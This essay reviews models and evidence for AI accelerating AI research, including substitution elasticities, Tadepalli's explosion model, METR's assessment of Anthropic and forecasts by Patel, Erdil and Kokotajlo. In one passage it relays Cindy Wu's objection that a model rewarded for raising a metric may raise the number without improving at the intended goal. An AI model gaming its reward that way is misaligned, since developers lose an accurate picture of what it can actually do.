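In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed a model of AI speeding up its own research. Suppose AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. They then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In the model, infinitely many doublings take a total of four years.

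Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four doublings still take 3.75 years in total, and computers are then 16 times as fast as at the start. After that, speed doubles every three months, so it increases 16-fold each year. It never becomes infinite, but it grows far faster than before.

Ord proves that, however large the gain in each round, ability can become infinite by some fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Few if any researchers expect ability to become literally infinite, so the proof's practical relevance is to how progress would accelerate. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up while AI shortened each round, settle at a much faster but steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and eventually level off.

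Some loops already take only seconds, such as an AI rewriting the software around itself, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the methods for training a model from scratch takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. The length of the loops that produce large gains matters most, and Ord suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report it.

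Retraining time is a weaker obstacle than a shortage of experiments. A three-month minimum still allows four generations a year, and each could be much better than the last. A σ of 0.5 would limit research effort to twice its present level while the number of chips stayed the same.

### What would a good experiment look like?

The 2026 papers make the question more precise but don't give a better estimate of σ. Some leave out experiments. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, accepts that compute for experiments could be a strong complement to research labour but leaves this to future work. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. Whitfill and Cunningham write in a note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck, including experiments, is not overwhelming, and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

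Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure how much progress each team makes. They suggest replacing some of the people with AI agents to reduce the cost. A company could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

A survey about doubling would probably not settle the matter, because the competing values of σ imply similar results for small changes. With equal weights, these values imply the following gains in research effort when labour rises and compute stays fixed.

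| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |

No manager can reliably tell a 33% gain from a 47% one. With a hundred times the labour, the predictions differ enough that a rough measurement could distinguish them. Laboratories could never hire enough people for such a test, but they can now run hundreds of AI agents on a single problem.

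Trammell proposes a similar test, in which increasingly large groups of agents get a fixed period to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model often used for such tests. This would show when extra agents start to duplicate one another's work. To measure the experiment bottleneck as well, the organisers would have to vary the compute available for test runs separately from the number of agents. They would also have to check whether the winning ideas still worked on a much larger model, and only a few companies have enough chips to do that.

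## Can AI research accelerate while other abilities are still missing?

AI does not have to rewire houses or look after clients to improve the training of AI models. If a system with large gaps could do most AI research, it might speed up progress first and fill the gaps afterwards. The missing abilities would then delay other kinds of work but not AI progress. Dwarkesh Patel, who argued in 2025 that AI's failure to learn on the job was decisive, now expects this to happen.

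According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel would have said earlier in the year that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November, Patel thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Patel expected AI at least as good as the best experts in every field to follow by 2030.

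### The argument from mathematics

Progress in mathematics did a lot to change Patel's view. The table follows Patel's account of it.

| Date | What AI models could do |
|---|---|
| 2023 | Could not reliably add four-digit numbers |
| 2024 | Solved hardly any problems from a high-school competition |
| 2025 | Won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| Earlier in 2026 | Solved open problems posed by Paul Erdős, though perhaps ones that people had neglected |
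| About October 2026 | Solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours |

The Millennium problems are seven famous questions, each with a million-dollar prize. The one in the table concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Patel also counts hundreds of other important results, some on questions that leading mathematicians and computer scientists had worked on for decades. One of these results disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among *n* dots can be exactly one unit apart.

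Patel accepts that AI is better at finding counterexamples than at building theories, and quotes Ord's point that there is little evidence of AI asking powerful questions. But Patel replies that this means AI solved a Millennium problem without the ability to ask such questions.

Patel then argues that the gap matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians value a proof largely for the understanding it brings, so inventing topology mattered far more than counting pairs of dots could. An AI company mainly wants a recipe that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain why it works. Working through thousands of unglamorous ideas would therefore be worth much more to the company than to a mathematics department.

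One example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years before its publication in 2017, because several researchers had already seen the uses of attention, its main component. Patel thinks current AI is unusually good at this sort of discovery, which takes persistence and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields.

The comparison between mathematics and AI research is weakest on how much computation it takes to check an idea. A computer can check a formal proof without training anything, but testing a new training method requires experiments. An AI that had proposed the transformer in 2015 would still have needed a lot of computation to find out how good it was, because the transformer's advantage shows mainly in large models.

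### From a narrow researcher to general ability

Automating AI research would not by itself produce an AI that edits video well. In a reply to critics later in November, Patel says current models are worse than people at almost everything, and that AI research is a special case because it has so many goals a computer can check. In Patel's view, GPT-6 is still a narrow system, but it does nearly everything much better than GPT-3 did. Patel expects that after a model such as GPT-7 or GPT-8, automated research will make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and thinks the resulting system would be about as general as a person.

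GPT-3 came out in 2020 and GPT-6 in 2026, so making the same progress in one year would be a sixfold speed-up. The rapid gains on Epoch AI's board game give some support to the idea that general progress fills particular gaps. But after six years of fast progress, models still can't replace the editor, and another jump of the same size could leave the same gaps or different ones.

### Who defines the goal?

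Cindy Wu, one of the critics, objected on X that "climbing a metric involves defining it". When developers reward a model for raising a number, the model may learn to raise it without getting better at what they wanted. Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is choosing a measure that resists this and building the data and practice tasks to go with it. A bad choice takes a lot of work to fix later.

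Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers train language models to predict text, and they can measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. They could also measure how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, or whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Patel adds that improvements found using one measure tend to help with other tasks. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and developers first built reasoning models for school mathematics and simple programming, but both now work across many fields.

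The reply on data is based on an experiment that Patel commissioned with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. They compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, and found that better data explained more of the improvement in the first stage of training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more synthetic data. People who know only machine learning can do this work, so Patel thinks an AI that knows only machine learning could do it too.

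Wu has the stronger case about which measures to use. GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of ARC Prize's unfamiliar puzzle games when it keeps its earlier reasoning, but Patel still can't use it as an editor. So a model can do very well on something close to one of Patel's own measures while the gap Patel cares about remains. In METR's trials, models were also weak at designing new tests of AI, the skill Wu has in mind.

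Patel could still be right, because people could go on choosing the measures while AI does the rest. A few hundred researchers who are good at choosing them could direct a very large amount of automated work. The economists' question then applies to research itself: how much faster can it go if AI does only some of its tasks?

### The share of tasks and the efficiency of the work

Karthik Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, models AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The model separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much research AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In the model, the numbers of chips and human researchers stay fixed.

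Earlier models usually measured all research labour in a single unit, which implied that enough weak researchers could replace any strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible. For example, no number of first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

In the new model, tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The table shows how much research gets done under the model's formula, as a multiple of what the human researchers would do alone.

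| AI labour, as a multiple of human labour | AI can do 50% of tasks | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 68 | 101 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 207 | 959 |
| Unlimited | 5.9 | 366 | 134,000 |

If AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research less than sixfold, because progress is limited by how fast people can do the other half. If AI labour is only ten times human labour, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% adds nothing, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Research increases a great deal only when AI labour keeps growing and AI keeps becoming able to do more of the tasks.

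In the model, a self-sustaining explosion would be impossible if people always had to do 5% of the tasks, for example because research still needed human taste. But with unlimited AI labour, research could still rise about 2,200-fold before reaching its ceiling.

### The two ratios

Ideas get harder to find, so whether progress accelerates depends on how much additional research achieves. Tadepalli estimates two ratios to measure this. The first is the number of times AI labour doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. The second is the number of times the ceiling in the table's last row doubles for the same increase in effort. That ceiling rises as people's share of the tasks shrinks. Progress accelerates only if both ratios exceed 1.

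The estimate for efficiency is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability it is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. At these estimates, doubling all past research effort would slightly more than double AI labour and raise the ceiling about elevenfold. At this elasticity, that rise in the ceiling would reduce people's share of tasks from, for example, 50% to 20%.

Both central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but the smaller one, 1.07, determines the speed of progress in the long run and is only just above it. At that value, each doubling of cumulative effort would make progress only about 5% faster. If cumulative effort initially doubled every year, the model's long-run formula implies a singularity after about 20 years. At 2.52, the top of the efficiency interval, it would take less than one year. A result just above the threshold is therefore hardly different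 in practice from one just below it.

The capability ratio depends on how tasks are divided between AI and people, which nobody records. Tadepalli estimates this from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI does the tasks shorter than its horizon and people do the longer ones. The model also assumes that long tasks become rarer according to a power law. If, for example, the share of tasks longer than *t* hours is proportional to 1/√*t*, each fourfold rise in the horizon halves the share left to people. In METR's data the horizon has doubled every four to seven months. At the faster rate, the horizon would quadruple and the human share would halve every eight months.

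This assumes that only a task's length makes it hard for AI. Deciding which experiment to run may take a good researcher ten minutes and still be beyond a model that can complete week-long coding tasks. Time horizons also seem to be much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks, and to grow more slowly. These are good reasons to think 3.45 is too high, but it would have to be more than three times too high for missing capabilities to prevent an explosion.

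### Why 49% is not a forecast

Tadepalli ran many simulations, varying the inputs within their uncertainty each time, and an explosion occurred in 49% of them. This figure is better understood as a sign that the central estimate lies almost on the threshold for an explosion and that the inputs are poorly known than as a probability.

Whether an explosion occurs depends most on the rate of efficiency progress, and published estimates of that rate differ about tenfold. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing this rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24%. Tadepalli regards the need to measure efficiency better as the main lesson, ahead of any precise probability of an explosion.

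The model also leaves out the experiment bottleneck and the need for chips to train new models, either of which could stop an explosion that the simulations allow. The 49% includes explosions no matter how slowly they start, so we can't infer from it when one might happen.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently, outsiders had to infer the pace of progress inside AI companies from the models those companies released. METR had much better access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks on the assessment, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI.

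METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier pace on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
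|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Anthropic's internal index of many tests | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The main estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

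METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier results, in which case some of the acceleration isn't real, or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do. The public evidence doesn't settle which is right, so the 1.4 figure deserves more attention than it gets in a headline of "twice as fast".

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, other causes alone would then have raised the pace by about 20%. METR thinks these other causes mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is also confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

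Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were unsure how to read it. Mowshowitz points out that the removed material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR's finding that there are none in sight is the part most relevant here, but the removal makes it among the hardest to assess.

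The redactions are less worrying for the estimate of overall pace, because METR was free to publish its main conclusions and Anthropic's own figures are similar. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just under two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold in July.

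### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
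2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not increased, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times.
3. The easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so after several months the researchers may need a speed-up of about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. That agreement is mildly reassuring, but people are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

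The second step assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and experiments. With an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone can at most double research effort. If progress in algorithms is proportional to research effort, labour alone could not then have made that progress two and a half times as fast. Either labour substitutes for experiments more easily than an elasticity of 0.5 implies, or Anthropic also ran more experiments.

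Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues for more experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips to work with. In the formula that Tadepalli borrows from Ryan Greenblatt, progress in software is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Progress would double if both inputs doubled, but would rise by only 46% if labour alone doubled. Less than half of the gain would therefore come from AI's labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below 50%, compared with METR's figure of 80%.

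METR ruled out *training* compute as the cause, but extra chips used for experiments could still be the cause. However, Tadepalli's argument is based mainly on Anthropic's incentive, which doesn't show how many chips its researchers received. AI also arguably caused the increase in chips, since Anthropic would otherwise have had less reason to buy them.

A software intelligence explosion is defined as happening with a fixed number of chips, so it matters how much of the acceleration comes from running more experiments. That part would stop once the number of chips stopped growing. For now it would continue, because Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing rapidly.

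### Tasks that AI completes inside the companies

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than the activity it measures.

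A follow-up in November, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), shows how uneven the intern's abilities are. In October, the company's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

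A doubling in seven months is very fast. But even though GPT-6 Astra's time horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, agents at OpenAI still fail more than half of the tasks that take an afternoon. The people who assign those tasks have little reason to give an agent work they expect it to botch, so the success rate across everything researchers do could be even lower.

AI's weakness at writing code for running models matters for Tadepalli's argument because this code determines how much work AI researchers can do on a given number of chips. That efficiency is the likelier bottleneck in the model. The 25% success rate suggests that AI helps least in one of the places where faster progress would matter most. It doesn't show that efficiency is about to stall, because people can still write this code and better model designs also improve efficiency.

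Spending shows how heavily researchers use these agents. Patel reports that the top tenth of users among OpenAI's researchers went from spending about $1,000 a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. This suggests that the company considers the agents worth the money, but it doesn't measure what they produce. Counting output can also mislead. Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in an earlier period, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

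Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a more useful measure, the amount of AI research that AI performs. By August, Claude "led" more than 26% of this work at Anthropic, up from under 1% in February. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projects from the company's data that Claude will lead its research by mid-2027 and come close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Six months of data is not much to base this projection on, especially if the last tasks to be automated are the ones that need judgement.

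The 26% is also hard to reconcile with a tenfold speed-up of labour. In the formula behind the earlier table, unlimited AI labour on 26% of tasks would multiply research by at most 2.2, and AI would have to do about 59% of tasks to multiply it by ten. Claude presumably also helps with the work that people lead, which the 26% leaves out. If that help doesn't explain the gap, the tasks must be less complementary than the model assumes, or the speed-up must be smaller than Cotra and Anthropic's staff believe.

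### Erdil and Kokotajlo

People can disagree about this evidence, mostly over what happens when the number of chips stays fixed. Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed this question in late November in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%.

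Erdil traces the disagreement to the "software-only singularity", a software intelligence explosion in which the supply of real-world data is also roughly fixed. This requires the feedback to continue through many tenfold improvements before it fades. Erdil gives it a 10–20% chance of happening within three years, because the evidence is too thin to justify a higher estimate.

This is consistent with Erdil's earlier case for explosive economic growth, which did not require the number of chips to stay fixed.

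Kokotajlo thinks AI research is slightly more likely than not to be fully automated in 2027, and expects it to speed up a lot after that, though with some uncertainty. Missing abilities have little effect on this forecast. Kokotajlo expects limitations such as the need for huge amounts of data to disappear fairly quickly once research accelerates, and Patel holds a similar view.

METR's result fits either position. Erdil describes the software-only singularity as something like ten years of progress in six months, or 20 times the normal pace. One would expect a doubling on the way to that pace, but also if AI were a very useful tool whose benefits were soon limited by a shortage of experiments. Tadepalli's efficiency ratio doesn't show which position is right either, because its interval extends well to both sides of 1.

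Although Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online game shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If those predictions came true but AI research still needed people, Kokotajlo's forecast would look only slightly worse, because Kokotajlo gave full automation in 2027 little better than even odds.
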